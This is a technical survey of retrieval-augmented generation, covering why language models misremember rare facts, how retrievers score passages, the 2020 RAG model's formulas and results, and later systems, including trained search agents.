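# Retrieval-Augmented Generation and the Reliability of Language Models

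## Background: facts in model weights and the argument for retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of text, and a language model then uses the results to answer a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name for a system built on Wikipedia. Today the collection may be an encyclopedia, a company's files or the open web. People use RAG mainly because language models alone get many facts wrong and lack any fact that appeared after their training. How well retrieval fixes either problem depends on how a model comes to state facts.

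### How a model comes to state facts

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Nobody enters facts one by one, but a network predicts its training text better if it gives "Florence" the highest probability after "Dante was born in", so the adjustments leave some trace of the fact in the weights. The facts in a model's weights make up its model memory, which researchers also call parametric memory. Experimenters have located and changed single associations in the weights, but no one can read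 through the weights like a file or correct them entry by entry.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled experiments that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-type models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and estimated their capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight. Models with far more than 7 billion weights still get many facts in Wikipedia wrong, so limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation for their errors.

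A model's weights stop changing when training ends. Its training text stops at a date called the training cutoff (September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5), and the weights contain nothing about later events until the developer trains the model again. The model may also lack facts from well before the cutoff if few people had written about the subject by then.

A model answers closed-book when it relies on its memory alone, without search. It produces right and wrong answers by the same procedure, because the network always has a most probable next word, even when the training text never contained the fact. The result can be a hallucination, a fluent statement that nothing supports. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an example from Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly described the contest but made up names for its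 challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles, which anyone can check against the organisers' archive. A model can also decline to answer, but models often guess instead, and Kalai and colleagues have given a statistical explanation for this.

These errors do the most damage in what Lewis and colleagues call knowledge-intensive tasks, which people could not reasonably be expected to do without an outside source. Question answering is the usual example. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes questions about the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim and the number of games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. Another example is fact checking, as in the FEVER test, where a system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither.

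### Why rare facts fail most

Two studies from late 2022 established that language models recall some facts more reliably than others. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer (for example, Dante and Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, because only about 60% of the documents in a sample that the researchers checked by hand were relevant to the question.

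Two results from Kandpal and colleagues suggest that models don't do worse on questions about obscure things just because those questions are harder. People given the relevant text did best on the rare questions, whereas the models did worst on them. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on the questions for which many documents had been removed, which is good evidence that the documents cause the recall, at least in a model of that size.

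In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem by looking at the popularity of the subjects asked about. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 19% right and GPT-Neo, a much smaller model with 6 billion weights, got 15%, so extra size helped very little on these subjects.

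Kandpal and colleagues found slightly more benefit from size. In their data, accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights. If that trend continued, a model would need a quadrillion or even a quintillion weights (the paper has both figures) to reach a competitive score. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but it makes clear why both groups turned to retrieval. One retrieved Wikipedia paragraph raised GPT-3's accuracy on PopQA by 7 points, and a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights and such a paragraph beat GPT-3 without one.

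Those scores are now out of date. In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question closed-book test by Haas and colleagues, with 55% correct. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72% for Gemini 3 Pro. Such scores depend partly on how readily a model guesses. When Epoch AI ran the same questions independently (*SimpleQA Verified*), Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, until Epoch AI added an instruction to give a best guess.

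Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test launched in October 2026, scores recall and guessing separately. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. Even the best models miss about a third of these questions from memory, but some now mostly decline to answer when they would once have made something up.

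The reason for the misses has also changed: recent models often fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it complete the text. To test recall, they removed the text and asked about the fact in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering immediately and 11–12% when they could reason in writing first. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 85% of its stored facts from widely read pages and 63% of those from little-read pages. Reasoning can also introduce errors, since Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues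 (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that inventing a fact while reasoning makes a model more likely to give a wrong final answer.

Calderon and colleagues' results do not show that storage is a solved problem, because they drew all their facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text. Li's 1,400 questions cover more obscure subjects, including computer scientists whose work has 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name such a person's field and one real piece of evidence for it, such as a paper or a co-author. Across 100 open-weight models, recall of obscure facts grew with the number of weights, but Li found no clear sign that better training methods had improved it over time for models of a given size.

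A recalled fact may also be only part of the record. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 32 models about matters on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The three strongest models gave at least one documented answer to more than 97% of the questions, but both answers to only about half. (Both answers had to be confirmable on the public web, so these facts are probably less obscure than PopQA's hardest.)

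So models now fail to recall a smaller and more obscure set of facts. They will always lack facts that their training text never contained, such as this morning's news or the terms of a firm's private contracts. Search can retrieve both, and it also helps with older facts. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on their 1,000 questions when models have search tools.

### How a system searches

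Engineers make a store searchable by cutting it into passages, each perhaps a paragraph long, and building an index, a version of the store arranged for fast lookup. The index reflects the store as it was when the index was built. A retriever then scores passages against the query and returns the best *k*, where *k* is small. Mallen and colleagues used one passage, and Kandpal and colleagues used three.

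The older way of scoring passages counts the words they share with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, needs no training. A passage scores points for every query word it contains, with more points for a rare word such as "Alighieri" than for a common one such as "city". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula lowers the scores of long passages because they contain more words of every kind. This method handles paraphrase poorly. If someone asks where the author of the *Divine Comedy* came into the world, the passage "Dante was born in Florence" shares almost no informative words with the question.

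Embeddings are a way round this. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and its training pushes questions and the passages that answer them towards similar lists. The retriever then compares a query **q** with a passage **d** by their inner product, which multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results:

**q** · **d** = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

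Real lists have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show how scoring works. A query (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 against a passage (0.8, 0.3) and 0.18 against a passage (0.1, 0.9), so the retriever ranks the first passage higher.

On PopQA, an embedding retriever called Contriever led to better answers overall than BM25. BM25 did better on the least popular subjects, plausibly because matching an unusual name exactly helps a lot there.

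The usual measure of a retriever is recall at *k*, the share of questions for which at least one of the top *k* passages contains the correct answer. With a single passage, Contriever's recall on PopQA was 0.42. Returning more passages raises recall but also gives the model more irrelevant text to read. Recall can overstate how useful the passages are, since a passage can contain the word "Florence" without any information about Dante's birth.

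Whether search helps depends largely on whether the retrieved text contains the answer. Adding a paragraph retrieved by Contriever corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of PopQA questions and made a right answer wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and 14% of those where it did harm. Mallen and colleagues therefore tried searching only for subjects below a popularity threshold and relying on the model's memory for the rest. This raised their best accuracy to 46.5%, about 5 points above any set-up that treated all questions alike.

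### The argument for retrieval

Adding a search, then, does not by itself make an answer reliable. The case for RAG is an argument with six premises, each of which has to hold for the question at hand:

1. The store holds the fact.
2. The retriever finds it.
3. The passages settle the question.
4. The model follows the passages when its memory disagrees with them.
5. The model writes only what the passages support. (Such an answer is *grounded*.)
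6. The passages are true and current.

Suppose an employee asks her firm's assistant how much parental leave she can take. The firm may never have loaded the policy into the document store, or the search may return the rules on sick leave. The search may also find the right document but return a passage that covers only staff in another country. The model may give the figure that appeared most often in its training data, or add a condition that appears in no passage. Or the search and the model may both work correctly, but the document is last year's. All six failures can look the same to the employee, because each can produce a confident sentence with a number in it.

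Advocates of retrieval often add a seventh claim, that citations let a reader check the answer. Lewis and colleagues already listed being able to inspect the retrieved text as an advantage. This claim needs separate evidence, because a system can answer correctly but link to the wrong page, or link to a page that supports its answer but is mistaken.

The six premises are harder to satisfy together than individually. Suppose, for illustration, that each holds for 95% of questions, independently of the others. Then all six hold for about 74% of questions (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735). For all six to hold for 95% of questions, each would have to hold for about 99.1%.

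The assumption of independence is probably false. An obscure subject is likely to have few passages in the store, and those may be hard to find and out of date, so failures will tend to occur on the same questions, leaving more of the other questions free of failures. Without the assumption, the share of questions on which all six hold could be anywhere from 70%, if no two failures coincide, to 95%, if they always do.

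The accuracy of such a system is also not 74%, because the model can answer some questions from memory when retrieval fails. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Current models have far more in memory and would presumably answer more of these questions. Such answers are correct but not grounded, so the reader has no passage to check them against.

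## The 2020 retrieve-then-generate model

By 2020, researchers had spent several years connecting neural networks to text that the networks could look up. The first memory networks, from 2014, needed training labels that marked which stored statements mattered for each question. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) removed that need. Its network compared the question with each stored statement by inner product, turned the scores into weights and learned from questions and answers alone. It stored only the latest 50 sentences of a toy story with a vocabulary of 177 words. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) extended the search to all of Wikipedia. Its system, DrQA, used word matching to pick five articles and a neural network to mark the stretch of text most likely to be the answer, but the search was not trained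 on the questions.

*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) made the search trainable. The retriever in its system, ORQA, first learned to match a sentence with the text around it. The system then learned both retrieval and reading from pairs of questions and answers. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) moved retrieval into pre-training, where the network used retrieved passages to help fill in blanked-out words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) then showed that a retriever could skip both steps and learn from questions paired with suitable passages. With a reader attached, its Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) answered 41.5% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for ORQA.

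All four Wikipedia systems copied their answers from the text. Lewis and colleagues instead used a general text generator. They also started with pretrained models for both main components so that the same method could handle question answering, fact checking and writing.

### Retriever, store and generator

The retriever, DPR, consists of two separate copies of BERT, a text-reading network with 110 million weights. One copy handles questions and the other handles passages, and each turns its input into a list of 768 numbers (Lewis and colleagues print 728, apparently by mistake). In DPR's own training, Karpukhin and colleagues contrasted the passage that answers each question with wrong passages. Most of the wrong passages were already in the batch, because each of its 128 questions reused the right passages for the other 127. The researchers also added one harder wrong passage per question,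 which BM25 ranked highly although it lacked the answer.

Because the two encoders work separately, the system can compute the numbers for every passage before any question arrives. A single network that read the question and the passage together could judge relevance more finely, but the system would have to run it on every passage for every question.

The store was English Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. The preparation removed tables, information boxes and lists, so no retriever could have found a fact that Wikipedia gave only in a table. Lewis and colleagues searched the store with FAISS, a software library for finding similar lists of numbers, in an approximate mode that skips most of the 21 million comparisons and may occasionally miss one of the best passages. The index took about 100 gigabytes of ordinary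 computer memory, or 36 after compression.

The generator is BART-large, which has about 400 million weights. Its developers had trained it to restore text they had deliberately damaged. The system joins the question and one retrieved passage into a single text and gives that to BART. BART processes each passage separately, so with ten passages it runs ten times, and a formula combines the ten sets of probabilities.

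### Two formulas for combining passages

The retriever first gives each passage a weight:

p_η(z | x) ∝ exp( **d**(z) · **q**(x) )

Here x is the input, such as a question, and z is a passage. **q**(x) and **d**(z) are the lists of numbers that the two encoders produce, and η stands for the retriever's trained weights. ∝ means "proportional to". The system scales the values so that they add up to 1, which makes the left side the probability that z is the passage to use for x. If one passage's inner product is about 0.405 higher than another's, it gets 1.5 times the weight, so if these were the only two passages, they would get 0.6 and 0.4.

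Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of using these weights. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage lies behind the whole answer:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p_η(z | x) × Π_i p_θ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Token allows a different passage for each token:

p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p_η(z | x) × p_θ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The remaining symbols are the same in both:

- y is the answer, yᵢ is its i-th token, and y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before that one.
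- θ stands for the generator's trained weights, so p_θ(…) is the probability that BART gives the next token after reading the question, one passage and the answer so far.
- Σ_z means adding up over the k passages that the retriever returned.
- Π_i means multiplying over all the tokens of the answer.
- ≈ is there because the exact sum would run over all 21 million passages. Leaving out the rest does little harm if their weights are close to zero.

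The formulas differ only in whether the system multiplies or adds first, but this order can change the result greatly. Suppose the retriever returns two passages with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and an answer has two tokens. Given the first passage, BART assigns the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and given the second, it assigns them 0.1 and 0.9.

RAG-Sequence: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.108 + 0.036 = 0.144

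RAG-Token: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.58 × 0.48 ≈ 0.278

This answer's first token is likely under one passage and its second under the other. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of both tokens under each passage, and each passage makes one of them unlikely. Equivalently, under RAG-Sequence the first token is evidence about which passage is in use. After that token, the first passage's weight rises from 60% to 93% (0.54 / 0.58), but that passage makes the second token unlikely. RAG-Token uses weights of 60% and 40% for every token, so the second passage keeps its full weight for the second token.

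Mixing lowers the score when one passage is better for both tokens. If the two second-token probabilities are swapped, RAG-Sequence gives 0.494 and RAG-Token gives about 0.360.

Mixing passages can also make the output less grounded, because a system can copy every token from a retrieved passage and still write a sentence that none of the passages supports. Suppose the two passages are about different people with the same name, one born on 3 March and the other on 5 May, and BART always copies the date from the passage it is given. RAG-Token then gives "3 May" a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, higher than the 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 it gives the second person's real birthday. RAG-Sequence gives "3 May" a probability of zero.

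### Training without marked passages

The training data for each task paired inputs with desired outputs, such as questions with answers, but did not indicate which passage to use. Lewis and colleagues therefore treated the passage as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the formula averages over. They adjusted the weights to minimize −log p(y | x) across the training pairs, which makes the desired outputs as probable as possible.

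Guu and colleagues had already worked out what this kind of training does to a retriever. Each step changes the score of a passage in proportion to

r(z) = [ p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) − 1 ] × p(z | x)

A passage's score rises if the right answer is more probable with that passage than on average, and falls otherwise. Under RAG-Sequence, the two-token answer above has a probability of 0.18 with the first passage, 0.09 with the second and 0.144 overall. For the first passage, r = (0.18 / 0.144 − 1) × 0.6 = 0.15, and for the second, r = −0.15.

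This method rewards a passage for making the answer more likely, even if the passage doesn't support it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about how many districts Alabama has, to which the answer is seven. Wikipedia also mentions that Alabama is one of seven states with a certain tax on food. That sentence has nothing to do with districts, but it could make "seven" more likely and so raise the passage's score.

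During this training, Lewis and colleagues updated BART and the question encoder but froze the document encoder. Any change to the document encoder would have made the stored numbers for all 21 million passages out of date. Guu and colleagues had recomputed their index every few hundred steps while training continued, but Lewis and colleagues got strong results without doing so.

The shortcut probably worked because DPR had learned from questions about Wikipedia and the store was also Wikipedia, a match that Siriwardhana, Weerasekera and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Models*. On Covid-19 research papers, news and conversations, they found that updating the question encoder alone could make results worse. In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, Cao,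 Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the original method on a set of conversational questions with a store of 68,000 passages. When they trained the document encoder as well and rebuilt the index every 100 steps, the method ranked the right passage first for 47.8% of questions, up from 39.0%. With Wikipedia, a single rebuild took them six hours, and rebuilding only every few thousand steps brought very little improvement.

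The 2020 paper's claim that the system learns with no direct supervision about which passages to retrieve is true only of the joint training. DPR had already been trained on marked passages for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and both were among the system's main tests.

Joint training sometimes failed altogether. In an appendix, Lewis and colleagues report that on tasks such as story generation the retriever "collapsed" and learned to return the same passages whatever the input. The generator then learned to ignore the passages, and the system did no better than BART alone. They suggest that stories depend less on specific facts, or that long outputs give the retriever a weaker training signal. The formula for r(z) shows why recovery is difficult. If the generator ignores the passages, the answer is equally probable with each of them, so r(z) is zero for every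 passage and the retriever gets no training signal. Guu and colleagues had warned of the same vicious cycle at the start of training, when a poor retriever returns unrelated text.

A milder version appeared on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions with full-sentence answers. For questions that were unlikely to benefit from retrieval, the model learned to fetch the same set of passages every time. Lewis and colleagues saw this as a convenient substitute for an explicit "no useful passage" option, which they had tried and dropped. But it also means that a system can show users passages it didn't use in its answer.

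### Choosing the words

The formulas score a given answer. To find one, the system has to search through possible answers, usually by beam search, which extends a few of the most probable partial answers one token at a time. RAG-Token works with standard beam search because the system can average BART's next-token probabilities over the passages at each step and use the average to extend the partial answers.

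RAG-Sequence is harder to decode because it multiplies the token probabilities for each passage before summing over passages. Lewis and colleagues ran a separate beam search for each passage and pooled the candidate answers. Some candidates turn up with one passage but not another, which leaves some of their probabilities missing. Thorough Decoding has BART compute the missing probabilities before summing over passages, while Fast Decoding treats them as zero. If the two-token answer above had turned up only with the first passage, Thorough Decoding would score it at 0.144 and Fast Decoding at 0.108.

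For question answering, Lewis and colleagues used 50 passages and Thorough Decoding with RAG-Sequence, which was practical because the answers were short. RAG-Sequence kept improving as they added passages, whereas RAG-Token's accuracy peaked at around 10, and they used 15 for that model. For longer outputs, they used 10 passages and Fast Decoding.

### Results on questions and claims

On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.5% and RAG-Token 44.1%, compared with 41.5% for DPR with its own reader and 40.4% for REALM. The closed-book comparison was T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion weights, about 18 times as many as the whole RAG system. Lewis and colleagues report its score as 34.5%, but the final version of *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), the source of that figure, gives 32.6%.

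RAG-Sequence scored slightly below DPR on the standard TriviaQA test, with 56.8% against 57.9%. On WebQuestions, a smaller set of questions from Google's search suggestions, RAG was less than a point ahead of a version of T5-11B with extra training on names and dates, which reached 44.7% without retrieval.

These scores count an answer as right only if it matches a reference answer, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. This penalises models that phrase answers freely. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of their model's "wrong" answers to Natural Questions by hand, only 62% were really wrong. The others were right but worded differently, right but missing from the references, or answers to questions that can't be settled without knowing when they were asked. RAG also phrases its answers freely, so 44.5% probably understates how often it was correct.

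A second problem works in the other direction. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that about a third of the test questions in Natural Questions were near-copies of training questions. They then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions:

| System | All questions | Question repeated from training | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
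|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR with reader | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B with extra training, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

T5-11B did best on questions repeated from training, where retrieval gave no advantage. On questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training, RAG answered 24.8% correctly and T5-11B 9.4%. The comparison with BART shows the effect of retrieval most clearly because RAG uses the same kind of generator. Without retrieval, BART answered fewer than 1% of the new questions correctly. The overall scores therefore overstate how well RAG handled unfamiliar questions and understate how much of that ability came from retrieval.

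The overlap may also explain some of RAG's correct answers when no retrieved passage contained the answer. RAG got 11.8% of these questions right, whereas a system that copies answers from the passages would get none. Lewis and colleagues note that a passage can contain clues to the answer without stating it word for word. Where BART instead relied on information stored in its parameters, some of that information probably came from the training questions.

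Lewis and colleagues tested how much the retriever contributed by comparing three versions of RAG-Sequence on the development questions of Natural Questions. The model scored 31.8% with BM25, which matches words, 41.2% with DPR frozen, and 44.0% with DPR's question encoder trained along with the generator. Most of the improvement over BM25 therefore came from the pretrained retriever, and joint training added just under 3 points.

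BM25 did better on the FEVER fact-checking test, plausibly because the test's claims are full of names. RAG chose the right verdict out of three for 72.5% of claims, against 64.0% for BART alone and 76.8% for the best specialised system, which was trained on marked evidence. When it only had to tell supported claims from refuted ones, RAG reached 89.5%, close to the 92.2% of a model that was given the correct evidence sentences. In 71% of cases, RAG's top passage came from an article that FEVER's annotators had used as evidence, and in 90% at least one of its top ten passages did. These figures compare only article titles, so the passage itself may have been about something else.

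### Results on writing

Lewis and colleagues also tested the system on writing clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants see a fact and name its subject. Given the subject, the model had to write the fact. For *The Divine Comedy*, BART listed the poem's three parts as the *Inferno*, the *Purgatorio* and the *Purgatorio*, while RAG-Sequence named all three correctly.

Human raters, who could look things up on the internet, compared 452 pairs of clues, one by BART and one by RAG-Token. They judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. They judged both good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and reached no majority in 20.8%. (The paper's text gives 17% as the share in which both were factual, which seems to confuse two rows of its table.) Retrieval had a large advantage, but in at least one pair in six, RAG wrote a clue that raters did not accept as factual,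 even though it could search all of Wikipedia.

One of these clues shows RAG-Token using both its memory and the store. The subject was Hemingway, and the model generated a clue saying that *The Sun Also Rises* is a novel by the author of *A Farewell to Arms*. One of the five retrieved passages mentioned the first title, and another mentioned the second. For each token, Lewis and colleagues calculated how much of its probability came from each passage. In the two-token example above, the first passage supplies 93% of the first token's probability, and the second passage supplies 75% of the second token's. As the model began each title, the passage containing that title dominated. After the title's first token, the shares evened out, so the passages that didn't mention the book made the rest of its title about as likely as the one that did.

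The obvious explanation is that BART's parameters already stored the titles. Lewis and colleagues tested this by giving BART the start of the clue without any passages. Given the first two words of *The Sun Also Rises*, BART completed the title correctly but then described the book as a novel by the author of *The Sun Also Rises*. Given the clue up to the "A" of the second title, it completed *A Farewell to Arms*. In this example, then, the passages determined which book came next, and BART's parameters supplied most of the words. The researchers chose this single example themselves, so it shows that passages and parameters can combine in this way but not how often they do.

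### Claims that went beyond the tests

Lewis and colleagues say in closing that RAG "hallucinates" less because it is more strongly grounded in factual knowledge, and that it offers more control and interpretability. The ratings support part of the first claim, since one generator of modest size wrote one-sentence clues that were more often true with retrieval than without it. But the raters tested correctness by judging whether outside sources confirmed each clue. Nobody checked whether the retrieved passages supported it, so the experiments did not measure groundedness. Lewis and colleagues also concede that Wikipedia, like any other source, will probably never be entirely factual.

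The paper presents some direct evidence for control, since replacing the index with an older one changed the system's answers about world leaders. Its case for interpretability rests mainly on the fact that people can read the stored passages. Apart from the Hemingway example, it includes no test of whether a reader could tell which passage an answer came from.

By August 2020, Fusion-in-Decoder had already beaten the system's record on Natural Questions, scoring 51.4% with a generator that could draw on 100 passages at once. Cao and colleagues later ran the 2020 training method with a newer retriever and Mistral-7B, a generator with 7 billion weights, and got 50.5%. They criticise the method for biasing the training signal by summing over only the top passages, but their replacement raised the score only to 51.1%, so the newer retriever and generator seem to have mattered much more than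 the change in training method.

They also note that "RAG" now usually refers to the general procedure of retrieving first and then generating, and that developers commonly train the two components separately. The generator in this procedure typically receives the question and all the retrieved passages as one text, so there is no sum over passages to compute and no set of weights to show how much each passage contributed to a word. Other researchers developed retrieval differently. For example, *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes RETRO, which retrieves from much larger stores.

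## What counts as external memory today

Engineers have since found many other ways to give a language model extra information, and several of them go by the name "memory". Three tests separate external memory from the rest:

- Reading: can a person read an entry?
- Editing: can someone change or delete an entry without retraining the model?
- Reporting: can the system report which entries it gave the model for a particular answer?

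Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system passes all three tests. Its entries are 100-word pieces of Wikipedia, its operators can replace the index, and a program can record what the retriever returned. Even in a system that passes, deleting a passage doesn't remove what the weights contain on the same subject, and a list of the passages a model received doesn't show which ones it used.

### From fused passages to pasted text

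The 2020 system ran its generator on one passage at a time and combined the resulting probabilities. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, which still encodes each passage separately, together with the question. However, its decoder, which writes the answer, can use all the encoded passages at once. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of passages. If the network processed them all as one text, it would compare every token with every other, and the time would grow with the square of the length. Going from 10 passages to 100 raised accuracy by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 points on TriviaQA.

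Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, built retrieval into ordinary text generation. Their model, RETRO, works in chunks of 64 tokens and after each one looks up similar chunks in a store of up to 1.75 trillion tokens. Extra layers let the model use the matches, and the text that followed each match in its source, while it writes the next chunk. With one twenty-fifth as many weights, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on a broad collection of text. The store contains plain text, so RETRO passes all three tests. But the store overlapped with the training data, so deleting a document from the store would not remove what the weights had learned from it.

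Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, directly tested the effect of editing the index. Atlas combines Fusion-in-Decoder with a retriever that learns alongside it. They collected questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott plays for (Arsenal, then Everton). They trained Atlas on 248 of these questions with the 2017 answers and a 2017 index of Wikipedia. It then gave the 2017 answer to 57.7% of 806 test questions. When they swapped in a 2020 index without retraining, it gave the 2020 answer to 53.1% and the 2017 answer to 10.2%. Some of the outdated answers may have come from the weights, and others from 2020 articles that mention a player's former club.

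All these systems needed special training, and RETRO also needed a modified network. In *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) avoided both by pasting one retrieved passage in front of the text that an unmodified model was continuing. They fetched a new passage every four tokens. With GPT-2 models, this improved next-token prediction about as much as doubling or tripling the number of weights, though better prediction doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. Because the method needs no access to the weights, it works with any model that accepts a prompt, including those that companies offer only over the internet.

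### How a search agent works

In the designs above, the query is simply the question or the latest stretch of text. A search agent writes its own queries, usually in a loop:

1. Plan: the model writes down what it needs to find out.
2. Query: it writes a search query between special markers, and the program running the model stops the generation there.
3. Read: the program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.
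4. Judge: the model reasons in writing about whether the results settle the question.
5. Search again: if something is missing, it writes another query.
6. Write: it gives its answer.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small agents of this kind. One of their example questions is in which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. For a single lookup using the question itself as the query, the best match would probably be the Wikipedia article on the perfume, which names Britney Spears but may not mention her birthplace. The article on Spears does mention it, but her name isn't in the question, so the retriever might rank that article below others about perfume. The generator would then have to supply the birthplace from memory. Its answer might well be correct, but the retrieved text would support only the singer's identity, not her birthplace.

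The agent first searched for the fragrance and found Spears's name. It then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. A third search, for the location of McComb, only confirmed what was in the previous passage. (Agents also sometimes search just to confirm what they remember.) A model that Jin and colleagues had trained without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

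### Training an agent to search

A developer can instruct a model to search in this way, but this worked badly with the small models in these experiments. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, two methods that relied on instructions averaged 23.9% and 20.6% over seven sets of questions, while a single lookup averaged 30.4%. With a model twice the size, the better of the two methods narrowly beat the single lookup, 31.0% to 28.1%.

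Jin and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt scored 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here x is the question, and y is the whole attempt, including the reasoning, queries, search results and answer. The score is r, and E[…] is its average over questions and attempts. KL measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, π_θ, have moved from those of a fixed reference model, π_ref, and β (0.001 here) sets the penalty for moving.

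One way to do this, called GRPO, is to sample several attempts at each question and compare each score with the group's average. If two of five attempts are correct, the average is 0.4, so the correct attempts are 0.6 above it and the wrong ones 0.4 below (the method may rescale these numbers). Training then changes the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. These updates exclude the search results, because the model didn't write them. The 7-billion-weight agent averaged 43.1% with the search results excluded and 34.3% with them included.

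The trained agent's advantage over a single lookup was larger on questions that need several steps. On the four sets of such questions, the agent averaged 36.1% and the single lookup 20.0%. On the three sets of simpler questions, they averaged 52.5% and 44.2%. Repeated searching doesn't explain all of this advantage, because the single-lookup system had no comparable training. Reinforcement learning also raised the closed-book average, which involves no search, from 18.1% to 27.6%.

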